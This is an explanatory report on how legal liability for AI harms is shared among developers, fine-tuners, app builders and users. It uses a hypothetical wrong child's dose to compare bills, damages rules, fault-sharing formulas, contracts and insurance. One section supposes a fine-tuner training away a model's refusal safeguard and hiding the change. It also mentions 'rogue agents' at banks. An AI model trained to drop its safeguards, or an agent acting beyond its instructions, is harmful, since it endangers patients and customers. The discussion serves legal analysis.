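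By the following day, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Their AI Agent Accountability Act would extend the federal law against hacking, with both criminal and civil liability. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. This standard is close to ordinary negligence, and stricter on developers than the "reckless design" standard Hawley had first announced. Operators would be liable for knowingly letting an agent run recklessly. The bill would not cover the child's injury, because a wrong dose is not hacking.

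Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a House proposal, would reduce the obstacles third parties face when they bring claims against developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). It might help the child, who is a third party because they had no dealings with any of the companies. The proposal was still a draft when Trahan presented it on 7 October 2026, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

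The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislators from July 2026, places the most responsibility on developers. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer could avoid manufacturer status only by proving that someone else's alteration caused the harm and changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. Routine fine-tuning, prompting and retrieval would not count as such an alteration. The bill would apply to any model that works across at least two areas of human thought and could cause death or serious injury without meaningful human control. That might well include the model behind the leaflet.

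Other proposals would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, covers errors made when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, uses AI to serve a client. The developer would be immune from civil liability if it had published specified information about the model's design and limitations and had not acted recklessly or deliberately. Lummis argued that predictable rules would encourage safer AI and leave professionals free to use their own judgment. A professional knows the client and has the training to notice a bad answer, so it makes some sense to hold the professional responsible for careless use.

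In March 2026 the White House made a broader recommendation, that Congress stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. This would be part of a single national policy to replace differing state rules. Supporters of this protection can fairly compare the developer of a general model, who can't supervise everyone who uses it, to a toolmaker whose customer commits a burglary. The comparison is weaker for a hosted model, because its developer can still cut off customers.

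| Measure | Who would be liable, and for what | Main defences or limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Anyone already liable under existing law | No defence that the AI acted autonomously; causation and others' fault remain open | In force in California |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers for defective systems; deployers for substantial modification or dangerous misuse | Reasonable care, for claims about design and warnings | Senate bill |
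| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents, for hacking | Reasonable precautions by the developer | Senate bill |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers, distributors and deployers, for harm from a defective frontier model | Unforeseeable alteration by someone else, which the developer must prove | Template for states |
| RISE Act | Professionals, under existing law | Developer immune if it discloses enough and is not reckless | Senate bill |

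Any of the federal bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and a member would have to reintroduce it.

### The child's injury with the app as supplied

Suppose first that nobody has removed a safeguard. The fine-tuned model invents a dose, the app builder's software doesn't check it, and the pharmacist prints it. The app builder is the clearest defendant. It sold a tool for making medicine leaflets but left out an inexpensive check on doses, and the pharmacist used the tool for its intended purpose, so there was no misuse. The pharmacist's failure to notice the error was foreseeable and probably doesn't break the causal chain.

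The fine-tuner sold a medical model, so it can hardly claim that giving dosing instructions was an unexpected use. The family could argue that the model was itself a defective component. The fine-tuner's best reply is that no medical model is reliable without a source to consult, and that it told the app builder to provide one.

The developer could make the same reply more strongly, because its model was not designed for medicine. That defense would be weaker if it had advertised the model for medical writing. If its engineers had helped design the leaflet maker, the family could also use the second part of the component rule, as Garcia did against Google.

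The pharmacy faces a negligence claim, since a careful pharmacist checks a child's dose before publishing it. The companies could still be liable even if the pharmacy is. The RISE Act might change the developer's position, but only if a court regarded selling thousands of leaflets to the public as a professional service to a client, which seems doubtful.

The app builder would have a much stronger misuse defence if the software had refused to state the child's dose and the pharmacist had got around the refusal, for example by asking for an adult's dose and changing the heading. A court would still ask whether the builder could have foreseen that pharmacists in a hurry would do this.

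### The same injury after the fine-tuner removes a safeguard

Now suppose the developer had trained its model to refuse to give a children's dose unless the request included an official source. The fine-tuner found that the refusals annoyed customers and trained the model to answer anyway. It then sold the model to the app builder without mentioning the change.

The fine-tuner becomes the main target because it removed a protection against this injury, concealed the removal, and supplied a component more dangerous than the original. The app builder looks less careless if it reasonably relied on the safeguard, but it can still be strictly liable for selling a defective product. If it knew the safeguard was gone, it was probably negligent as well. The pharmacist's position doesn't change.

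The developer can argue that its model was safe when supplied. This may not be enough if the developer should have foreseen that someone would remove the safeguards. Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, even unintentionally. A licence that prohibited removing them would show that the developer foresaw the danger and tried to prevent it. The family would have to show what more the developer could reasonably have done, such as testing the fine-tuned versions it hosted. Such testing is harder to expect of a developer that has published its model's parameters, although a court could ask whether publishing them was reasonable.

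The Future of Life Institute's bill would leave the developer liable as a manufacturer in most such cases. It excludes any modification that the developer knew or should have known its release would enable, and it directs courts to consider how well a model's safeguards resist removal by fine-tuning. The AI LEAD Act would probably put more of the blame on the fine-tuner if a court treated it as a deployer that had substantially modified the system.

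The family would also have to prove that removing the safeguard made a difference. An expert could test this by trying the same prompts on the developer's original model, as with the copied drawing. If the original often invents a dose too, the safeguard never worked properly, and the family again has a case against the developer.

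## Dividing the loss and passing it on

The injured child's family may have claims against several companies and the pharmacy, but it can be compensated for its loss only once. A court that holds more than one of them liable must decide how much the family can demand from each. The liable parties then have to divide the cost among themselves, and their contracts and insurance policies often change who finally pays.

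To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the app builder licensed its model directly from the developer, with no fine-tuner involved, and the child's injury costs $900,000.

### When one party can't pay

Under joint and several liability, the family can demand the whole $900,000 from any liable party. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The family gets the full sum either way if every party can pay, but under several liability it loses whatever a party can't pay.

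American states differ on joint and several liability. Florida abolished it for most negligence cases in 2006. California generally keeps it in negligence cases for economic losses, such as medical bills, but makes each defendant pay only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering.

Suppose a court assigns 40% of the responsibility to the developer, 40% to the app builder and 20% to the pharmacy. Of the loss, $300,000 is for pain and suffering. The app builder is bankrupt and uninsured.

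| Rule | Developer pays | Pharmacy pays | Family receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $600,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| California's mixture | $520,000 | $260,000 | $780,000 |
| Several liability | $360,000 | $180,000 | $540,000 |

The first two rows are based on the assumption that the solvent parties split the app builder's unpaid share in proportion to their own shares. Some jurisdictions instead leave the unpaid share with whichever party the family sued.

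The case for joint and several liability is that the child, unlike the other parties, is innocent. The developer and the pharmacy also chose to do business with the app builder and could have asked whether it was insured, while the family had no such chance. But a company with 5% of the responsibility can end up paying all the damages because it is the only one with money. In AI cases that company will often be the developer, which may never have heard of the pharmacy.

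Several liability also makes the family's case harder to prove. Each defendant gains by blaming someone who isn't in court, such as an anonymous fine-tuner on Hugging Face, and a long chain may include many such people. The family would lose whatever share the court assigned to them.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive uses joint and several liability, so if one liable company goes bankrupt, the others must cover its share. If all of them are insolvent, member states may choose to compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably one that doesn't use public money. This could matter for software from small firms, because victims can generally sue up to ten years after a product reached the market, and the app builder may have closed by then.

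### Contribution and recourse

A party that has paid more than its share can claim contribution from the others. In the first row of the table, the family might collect all $900,000 from the developer, which would then have to pursue the pharmacy for $300,000. A defendant, rather than the victim, therefore has to find and sue the other parties.

In many American states, a defendant that settles in good faith is protected from contribution claims by the other defendants. If the pharmacy settled early for $50,000, the developer and the app builder would still owe $850,000 and couldn't recover any of it from the pharmacy, even if a jury would have assigned the pharmacy a larger share of the loss.

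In the EU, a company that has compensated the victim can claim against others that are liable under the directive. This is called recourse. National law determines each party's share and whether the company can recover anything from a careless pharmacy, which usually isn't liable under the directive.

The directive has one special rule, for small software suppliers. A manufacturer that builds another firm's software into its product has no right of recourse against that firm if two conditions hold:

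- The supplier was a micro or small enterprise when its software first reached the market, which roughly means that it had fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.
- The manufacturer agreed in a contract to waive its right of recourse.

A start-up belonging to a large group doesn't qualify, because the test counts its partner and linked companies as well.

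Suppose a fine-tuner with 20 staff did supply the model and had obtained such a waiver. If the family collected $900,000 from the app builder, the app builder would have to absorb the fine-tuner's share. But the waiver doesn't bind the family, which could instead sue the fine-tuner for the whole amount. The family would probably sue the larger company, so the waiver is still worth having. For a bigger supplier, the directive leaves the effect of a waiver to national law.

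### Averaging what each fault added

None of these rules determines what the shares should be. American juries usually assign percentages by judging how careless each party was and how closely its conduct was connected to the harm. Game theorists and computer scientists have proposed more exact methods.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the best known in 1953, as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. Others have since used it to divide costs. Imagine that the parties' faults occur one after another, and record how much each fault adds to the loss. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

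φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!(n−|S|−1)!/n!]·[v(S∪{i})−v(S)]

Here φᵢ is party i's share and n is the number of parties. S is any group of the other parties, including the empty group, and v(S) is the loss that group's faults alone would have caused. The second bracket is therefore the loss added by party i's faults. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the parties in which exactly the members of S come before party i.

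Suppose the developer's model gets two numbers in the leaflet wrong, the single dose and the daily maximum. The app builder left out a check that would have caught the wrong daily maximum but not the wrong single dose. The child's injury costs $900,000. With the check, the injury would have been milder and cost $300,000. If the model had got both numbers right, leaving out the check would have caused no harm.

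| Order | Loss added by the developer | Loss added by the app builder |
|---|---|---|
| Developer first | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| App builder first | $900,000 | $0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | $600,000 | $300,000 |

With two parties, the first bracket is always one half. The developer's share is half of $300,000 plus half of $900,000, which is $600,000. The app builder's share is half of $0 plus half of $600,000, which is $300,000.

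The averaging settles a dispute over whose fault to count first, which neither company could otherwise win. The developer wants its own fault counted first, so that the app builder's missing check accounts for $600,000, while the app builder wants the missing check counted first, when it would add nothing. The order in which the companies acted doesn't help, since the worse injury required both faults.

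*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) applies the method to blame and gives three conditions for a fair division. The shares must add up to the total, and parties that contribute in the same way must get equal shares. A party's share must also not fall if its fault adds at least as much to every possible group as before. The mathematician H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three.

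The argument is strong if one accepts the conditions, but none of them covers carelessness. A developer that tested its model for months would owe as much as one that never tested it, if their errors added the same loss. A court that cares about fault would have to adjust the figures.

The result also depends on who counts as a party. Suppose the court adds the pharmacy, whose pharmacist could have prevented any injury by correcting both numbers. The parties can now be ordered in six ways instead of two, and the shares become $350,000 for the developer, $350,000 for the pharmacy and $200,000 for the app builder. The developer and the pharmacy pay the same because no injury happens unless the model makes an error and the pharmacist misses it. The developer pays $250,000 less although its conduct is unchanged, so every defendant has a reason to bring in another party.

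### Counting how far each fault was from being decisive

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure something slightly different. They start from the ordinary idea that an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails when there are more causes than the outcome needs. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote changed the result, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody's vote caused the victory.

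They define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the act became decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides to make it 6–5, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, every winning vote is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. An act that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

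These numbers are not shares of anything. In the 11–0 election they add up to 11/6, and in the 6–5 election to 6. Another of their examples, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, can produce totals above, equal to or below one:

| What happens | Suzy's degree | Billy's degree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the bottle takes both rocks | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One rock is enough, and both hit together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
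| One rock is enough, and Suzy's hits first | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the last row, Billy's rock didn't break anything, so he gets nothing. Suzy's degree is still only 1/2 because the bottle would have broken without her, unless Billy had also held back. (This assumes that Billy's throw could not have missed. If the calculation allows for a miss, Suzy's degree is 1.)

The severe injury in the leaflet case resembles the first row. It required both the model's errors and the missing check, so the developer and the app builder each have a degree of 1. A court could rescale the degrees to add up to 1, but each company would then owe $450,000. This equal split doesn't account for the $300,000 of harm that the developer's error would have caused anyway.

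One way to fix this is to divide the injury first. The developer alone caused the first $300,000. The other $600,000 required both faults, so the companies split it equally. The developer then owes $600,000 and the app builder $300,000, the same amounts as under the Shapley value. Courts already separate injuries this way when they can tell which defendant caused which part, so the Shapley result is closer to existing law than one might expect from its formula.

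Chockler and Halpern's measure has some support from psychology. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged how responsible the members of a group were for the group's result in a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted their judgments better than a simple test of whether each player had made the difference, and better than a test based on how far off each player's count was. But people may judge companies differently, and no one in the experiments had to divide a financial loss.

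Chockler and Halpern also acknowledge that in American injury law, a wrongdoer's responsibility to the victim doesn't normally shrink because someone else was also a cause. If Suzy and Billy break a $100 bottle together and Billy has no money, its owner can collect the whole $100 from Suzy under joint and several liability. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility would be more useful when Suzy then tries to recover something from Billy.

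### What the parties knew

Degrees of responsibility assume everyone knows all the facts. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame. It is a party's average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible before it acted, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. If the app builder believed there was a 2% chance that the model would get the daily maximum wrong, and a check would have been decisive in that case, its degree of blame for leaving out the check is 0.02.

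Liability often depends on what a party should have known. If published tests had shown the error in 20% of leaflets, the family's lawyer would argue for a figure of 0.2. Neither number is a sensible share of $900,000, but the difference between them shows how much more blame the app builder deserves for ignoring the tests.

### The evidence either method needs

Before dividing a loss, a court has to decide whose faults helped cause it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares Chockler and Halpern's definition with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test. Under that test, a fault is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Both the test and the definition can handle cases where either of two faults would have been enough on its own.

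The Shapley value then requires a figure for the loss that each possible group of faults would have caused. With two parties there are three such groups, and with the four layers there are fifteen. Only one of the fifteen occurred, so an expert would have to estimate the loss for the other fourteen. Chockler and Halpern's measure doesn't need dollar amounts, but it does require a reliable account of what would have happened if particular companies had acted differently.

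Experts can get some of this by running the same prompts with the check switched on and off and counting the wrong doses, which is easier than recreating a car crash. But they need the exact version of the model that wrote the leaflet, which the developer may have replaced, and the test would not show how badly a smaller overdose would have hurt this child.

The tests would often produce only probabilities. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, whose spraying raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If the neighbour catches one, there is a one in three chance that Joe's spraying caused it, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3. On a loss of $300, that suggests he should pay $100. A fine-tuner that raised the rate of wrong doses by the same amount would have the same degree of blame. But courts in many places ask whether causation is more likely than not, and the victim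 would get nothing if the chance were only one in three.

The formulas depend on so many estimates that a precise result can make a guess look like a measurement. They are probably more useful for exposing bad arguments than for calculating awards. One such argument is that a missing check deserves no blame because it was harmless on its own.

### Borrowing from Superfund

Another response is to make the companies produce the evidence. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) argues that every layer of an AI system reflects deliberate human choices. Hilbert would set each party's share according to how far its intentions shaped the harmful output. Since victims will find those shares hard to prove, he suggests borrowing from Superfund, the 1980 American law on cleaning up polluted sites. Under that law, each contributor has to show that it should pay less.

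Superfund is harsher than ordinary negligence law. Liability is strict, and a company that contributed to the pollution may have to pay for the entire clean-up unless it proves a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court agreed that two railways that owned part of a contaminated site had proved one. The trial judge had considered what fraction of the land they owned, how long they had leased it out, and which chemicals had spilled there. These figures gave the railways a share of about 6%, which the judge raised to 9% to allow for error.

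Shifting the burden of proof makes sense for AI because the companies hold most of the evidence. A developer could use good records to prove that its role was limited, and would risk paying for everything if it had kept none. The family also would not have to understand how the model was made.

It is less clear what the companies would measure. A leaflet has no equivalent of acres or years of ownership, and the amount of computation each company used is a poor guide to who caused a wrong dose. Hilbert's own criterion, how specific each party's intentions were, would put more responsibility on the app builder and the user, who had medicine leaflets in mind, than on the developer, but it doesn't produce percentages. Small firms would also find it harder than large ones to pay for the necessary experts.

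Hilbert mentions two alternatives that avoid dividing responsibility case by case. The United States taxes every dose of certain vaccines to finance a compensation fund, and about 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear operators must pay into a common insurance pool. An AI fund could pay the child quickly, and Hilbert presents such funds as an addition to liability based on fault. But someone would still have to decide how much each company contributes, so companies would dispute the size of the levy instead of their shares of the blame.

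### Caps and usage policies

Companies rarely leave these questions entirely to a court. Their contracts usually shift losses towards the customer, who tends to have less bargaining power.

OpenAI's standard business terms in 2025 limited its total liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose the developer's contract has the same cap and the app builder paid the developer $20,000 in that period. The app builder has compensated the family in full and wants to recover the developer's $600,000 share. Whether the cap covers contribution claims depends on its wording and on national or state law. If it does, the app builder recovers $20,000 and bears the other $580,000 itself.

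Usage policies restrict what customers may do with a model. Since October 2025, OpenAI's policy has prohibited tailored medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A leaflet-making tool sold to pharmacists could comply with such a rule, but the same tool sold to supermarkets might not.

A business customer that breaches the terms can lose money as well as access to the model. Under the same 2025 terms, business customers agreed to indemnify OpenAI, meaning to cover third parties' claims against it that arose from prohibited uses or from the customers' own applications. With such a clause, a developer that paid the family could demand its money back from the app builder, however a court would have divided the loss. The indemnity would be worthless if the app builder were bankrupt.

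### Copyright indemnities and their exclusions

For copyright claims, some developers indemnify their customers instead of being indemnified by them. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI announced in 2023 that they would defend certain paying customers against claims that the output of their AI products infringed copyright. This reassured businesses that could not check what was in the training data.

The exclusions are important. In the 2025 version of its terms, OpenAI's promise did not apply if:

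- the customer or its users knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe;
- they had disabled or ignored filters or other safety features;
- someone had modified the output or combined it with products from elsewhere;
- the customer had no right to use its prompts or fine-tuning data; or
- the claim concerned trade marks and the use of the output in trade.

Microsoft similarly requires customers to use its content filters and other safeguards.

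These conditions suit a company whose employees use the developer's own chatbot, but they suit the leaflet chain much less well. The app builder combines the model with its own software, and the pharmacist may crop the copied drawing and place it beside other text. Either step might mean the indemnity no longer applies, even though the drawing came from the developer's training data. The pharmacy also has no contract with the developer. If the illustrator sues the pharmacy, the pharmacy can rely only on whatever the app builder promised, and a small app builder may have promised nothing.

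Some of the exclusions are reasonable. A developer shouldn't have to pay when a customer deliberately copies a drawing or turns off a working filter. The exclusion for combining products is harder to defend, because developers sell API access so that customers can build it into their own products.

### Banks and their customers' AI agents

Contracts are also starting to determine who pays when an AI agent loses someone's money. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who gave an agent their login details would bear the losses (ActuIA, 2026, *Agents IA*). Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the same day that the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts because of the risk from "rogue agents" (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*).

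Other banks followed. In November, Citi changed its terms to treat anything an outside agent does with a customer's account as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent, as 송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. From 24 November, Wells Fargo's customers were also responsible for their agents' mistakes, according to Colliander (2026) in *Bankerna*.

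The banks can argue that the customer chose the agent and that they have no relationship with the company that made it. They also have commercial reasons. Colliander notes that the banks are building their own AI assistants, and lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Albu reports that Bank of America is restricting agents only until it has worked out who is liable for the payments agents authorise.

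A customer who can't recover from the bank could turn to the agent's developer, but the developer's liability would also be capped. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 limited its liability to $100 or the fees from the past 12 months, whichever was greater. Under such a cap, someone who pays $20 a month and loses $5,000 could recover at most $240. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't help a European customer, because it doesn't cover this kind of financial loss.

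In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives bank customers some protection that a contract can't remove. A customer who promptly reports an unauthorised payment generally loses no more than $50. It's unclear whether a payment by an agent counts as unauthorised, because the limit doesn't normally apply when customers give their card or login details to another person, who then makes a payment they didn't want. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, has warned that customers who use agents may therefore lose this protection.

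The customer's position is weakest if the agent misunderstood an instruction. If a criminal stole the login details from the agent, the limit should arguably still apply regardless of Citi's terms, because the customer never gave the details to the criminal. Whether software counts as "another person" is also debatable. California is examining whether banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

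### What contracts can't do to an outsider

A bank's customer has accepted the terms, even if few people read them, but the child and the illustrator haven't accepted any. A contract binds only those who agree to it, so the developer's cap doesn't reduce what the developer owes the family, and the app builder's instruction to check every dose doesn't deprive the illustrator of a claim. The EU directive states this rule explicitly for injured people.

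The same holds for indemnities. If the app builder has promised to cover all claims about the leaflet maker, the family can still sue the developer. The developer has to pay the family itself and then claim the money from the app builder.

Contracts can still hurt outsiders indirectly. If every contract in the chain pushes losses towards an app builder that is a small company with few assets, the contracts assign the losses to the party least able to pay. Joint and several liability protects the family from this as long as another liable party can pay. Under several liability, an indemnity doesn't change the family's shortfall, because each party still owes the family the same amount.

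If the child's health insurer paid for the treatment, it can often take over the family's claim for those costs and sue the companies itself. The directive allows this where national law or a contract transfers the claim.

### What insurers cover and exclude

The pharmacy's ordinary liability insurance may not cover harm caused by the leaflet. For years such policies didn't mention AI, so insurers were unsure what they had agreed to cover. Some have now started to exclude it. Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest excludes bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI, and a category of other harms that includes defamation. If the pharmacy's policy contains that exclusion, it probably won't pay for the child's injury.

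The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further, with an exclusion for professional liability and some other policies that applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. A pharmacist's professional policy would normally be the one most likely to cover a wrong dose, so a clause like this could leave the pharmacy to pay its share itself. Insurers don't have to use these exclusions, and a business may be able to negotiate their removal for a higher premium.

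Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has done so since 2018, with policies that pay if a system performs worse than its supplier promised. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for claims caused by underperforming AI, such as a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. This kind of policy helps an app builder whose product gets worse after an update, but it may not help one whose leaflet maker has always got one dose in a thousand wrong, because its performance hasn't changed.

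The largest developers may face claims that their insurance does not cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle such claims.

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because premiums from the many customers without claims can then cover the few who have them. A house fire in Leeds doesn't make one in Lisbon more likely. But if thousands of products depend on the same model, one faulty update could produce wrong doses in all of them on the same day. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company but not 10,000 losses at once.

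## Which rules make each layer take care

Damages and insurance move the cost of the child's injury from one party to another, but they can't undo the injury. The prospect of paying might prevent it, because a company that expects to bear a loss has a reason to spend money on avoiding it. The choice of who pays therefore also affects how carefully each layer works.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard model in 1980. Care costs money and so do accidents, and the aim is to make the total as small as possible. If the developer spends x on care and the app builder spends y, the total is

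x + y + p(x, y) · H

H is the size of the harm and p is its probability, which falls as either company spends more. The expected harm is p times H. The best result usually includes some accidents, because preventing the last few would cost more than the harm they do.

### Two companies and one risk

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that an error in the leaflet maker injures many children at once, causing $10 million of harm. The developer can spend $200,000 a year testing its model on medicine doses, and the app builder can spend the same amount checking doses against an official source. Each measure halves the chance that would otherwise remain.

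| Who takes care | Cost of care | Yearly chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One company | $200,000 | 5% | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| Both companies | $400,000 | 2.5% | $250,000 | $650,000 |

Both companies should take care, since the second measure costs $200,000 and prevents $250,000 of expected harm.

If the developer alone is strictly liable, it will spend $200,000 on precautions to halve a $1 million expected loss. The app builder owes nothing, so it spends nothing. The total cost is $700,000, including the remaining $500,000 expected loss.

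Splitting every loss equally does no better, though it looks fairer. Once the developer takes care, the app builder's measure would save $250,000, but half of that saving would go to the developer. The app builder won't spend $200,000 to save itself $125,000. The developer can reason the same way, so each company would rather wait for the other to act.

No other fixed split works either. Once one company takes care, the other saves more than $200,000 by taking care too only if it bears more than 80% of the loss, and they can't both bear that much.

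The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in 1982. When the members of a team share one result and nobody can verify how hard each of them worked, no way of dividing the whole result gives every member the right incentive, because each supplies all of their own effort but receives only part of what it produces. One solution is to make the companies pay more in total than the loss. If each had to pay the full $10 million, with half of the money going to the state, both would take care. But they would also have a strong reason to hide the error, because a $10 million harm would cost them $20 million between them.

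A negligence rule avoids the problem by basing liability on what each company did. Suppose a careless company must pay the whole loss, two careless companies share it, and the developer pays if neither was careless. If the developer takes care, the app builder can spend $200,000 on care and owe nothing, or spend nothing and expect to pay $500,000, so it takes care. The developer then bears any remaining loss. It can expect to pay $500,000 without its own measure or $450,000 with it, including the cost of the measure, so it takes care too. The total expected cost falls to $650,000.

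This rule requires a court to decide how much care was enough and whether each company took that much. A court can judge a missing database check fairly easily, but a choice about training data is much harder to judge.

Companies can sometimes correct a bad rule by contract. If the developer alone were liable, it would gain $250,000 from the app builder's check, so it could pay the app builder $225,000 a year to do the check, and both would be better off. But a developer with thousands of API customers would have to make sure each one kept its promise, and a developer that publishes its model's parameters may not know who its users are.

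### Finding the cheapest cost avoider

Sometimes only one company needs to take care. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing losses on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose the developer's measure costs $300,000 instead of $200,000. The total cost is $700,000 if only the app builder takes care, $800,000 if only the developer does, and $750,000 if both do. The best rule would then make only the app builder liable.

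The cheapest cost avoider depends on the kind of harm. The app builder can probably prevent wrong doses most easily, because it knows its product makes medicine leaflets and can look the doses up. The developer may be better placed to prevent copied drawings, by removing duplicate pictures before training. If the pharmacist types the wrong medicine into the request, the pharmacist can catch the mistake with little effort by rereading it. A rule that always placed the blame on the same layer would therefore often place it on the wrong one.

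A court may not know which party is the cheapest cost avoider. For such cases, Calabresi suggested placing the loss on the party that can most easily find out who it is and pay them to take care. A developer that hosts its model and has a contract with the app builder might be that party, but the child's family isn't.

### A company with too little to lose

The negligence rule worked because the app builder could expect to pay $500,000 if it was careless. Now suppose it has only $1 million in assets and no insurance. With the developer taking care, a careless app builder has a 5% chance of losing $1 million, an expected loss of $50,000, so it won't spend $200,000 to avoid that. The developer still takes care because it has to cover the rest of the harm, but the total goes back up to $700,000.

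The app builder is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay for the harm it might cause. It would need more than $4 million in assets for taking care to be worthwhile under negligence, and more than $8 million under strict liability, where care would only halve its chance of paying instead of removing it. Negligence can therefore be the better rule for a company with limited assets, as long as courts recognise good care.

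Compulsory insurance encourages care only if the insurer charges careless companies more or refuses to cover them. With a flat premium, the app builder would have no more reason to check its doses than before. A developer that must cover its customers' unpaid debts has a reason to vet those customers, but it might refuse small customers, including careful ones.

### The pharmacist's check and the number of leaflets

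Pharmacists can also take care by reading every leaflet before printing it. Suppose this would catch one error in ten and cost $15,000 a year in total for the pharmacists' time. If both companies take care, the reading prevents $25,000 of expected harm and lowers the total cost from $650,000 to $640,000. At $40,000, the reading would be worthwhile only if at least one of the companies had been careless. How much a pharmacist should check therefore depends on whether the companies took care, which the pharmacist usually can't see.

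If the companies had to pay for every injury and the pharmacy never did, the pharmacist would have no financial reason to check, though professional discipline and conscience would still matter. The risk of a negligence claim against the pharmacy gives the pharmacist a financial reason.

Shavell also separated care from the level of activity, meaning how often people do the risky thing. Suppose each leaflet causes 25 cents of expected harm even when the companies and the pharmacists all take care. If careful parties owe nothing, the price leaves out that harm, and a pharmacy will order a leaflet it values at only 10 cents more than the price. Strict liability would add the 25 cents to the price, and the pharmacy wouldn't order the leaflet.

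The developer bears the remaining loss under the rule described above, so it could pass on the 25 cents by charging for each use. A flat monthly fee would not discourage anyone from making an extra leaflet, and a developer that gives its model away cannot pass on the loss through its price.

### When a weak safety rule backfires

The calculations so far leave out how the companies share revenue. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models this as a game between a developer and a specialist, which could be a fine-tuner or an app builder. The two first agree how to divide the revenue, which grows with the model's performance. The developer then pays to bring the model to a chosen level of performance, and the specialist decides whether to pay to improve it. Some specialists improve the model, others free-ride by selling it as it is, and the rest stay out of the market.

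Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add minimum safety standards to the game. In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Both companies maximise their own profit and must meet any standard or leave the market. If they split the revenue equally, the model gives these results:

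| Minimum standard | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The weak standard in the second row makes the product slightly less safe than having no standard. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell anything, so it stops investing in safety. The specialist then does all the safety work, but only enough to reach 0.49, and makes almost no profit.

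Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard aimed only at the specialist reduces safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue and costs take this form. The standard has to be lower than the safety level the companies would have reached anyway, since a higher one can't reduce safety if they stay in the market. The reduction is larger and occurs over a wider range of standards when the developer takes more of the revenue.

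The outcome in the third row is safer and leaves both companies better off. Without a rule, they could promise each other to invest more, but the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise once the developer had invested. The standards let each company rely on the other's promise. Laufer and colleagues found similar patterns when they added performance as a second attribute and solved 49,686 versions of the game by computer.

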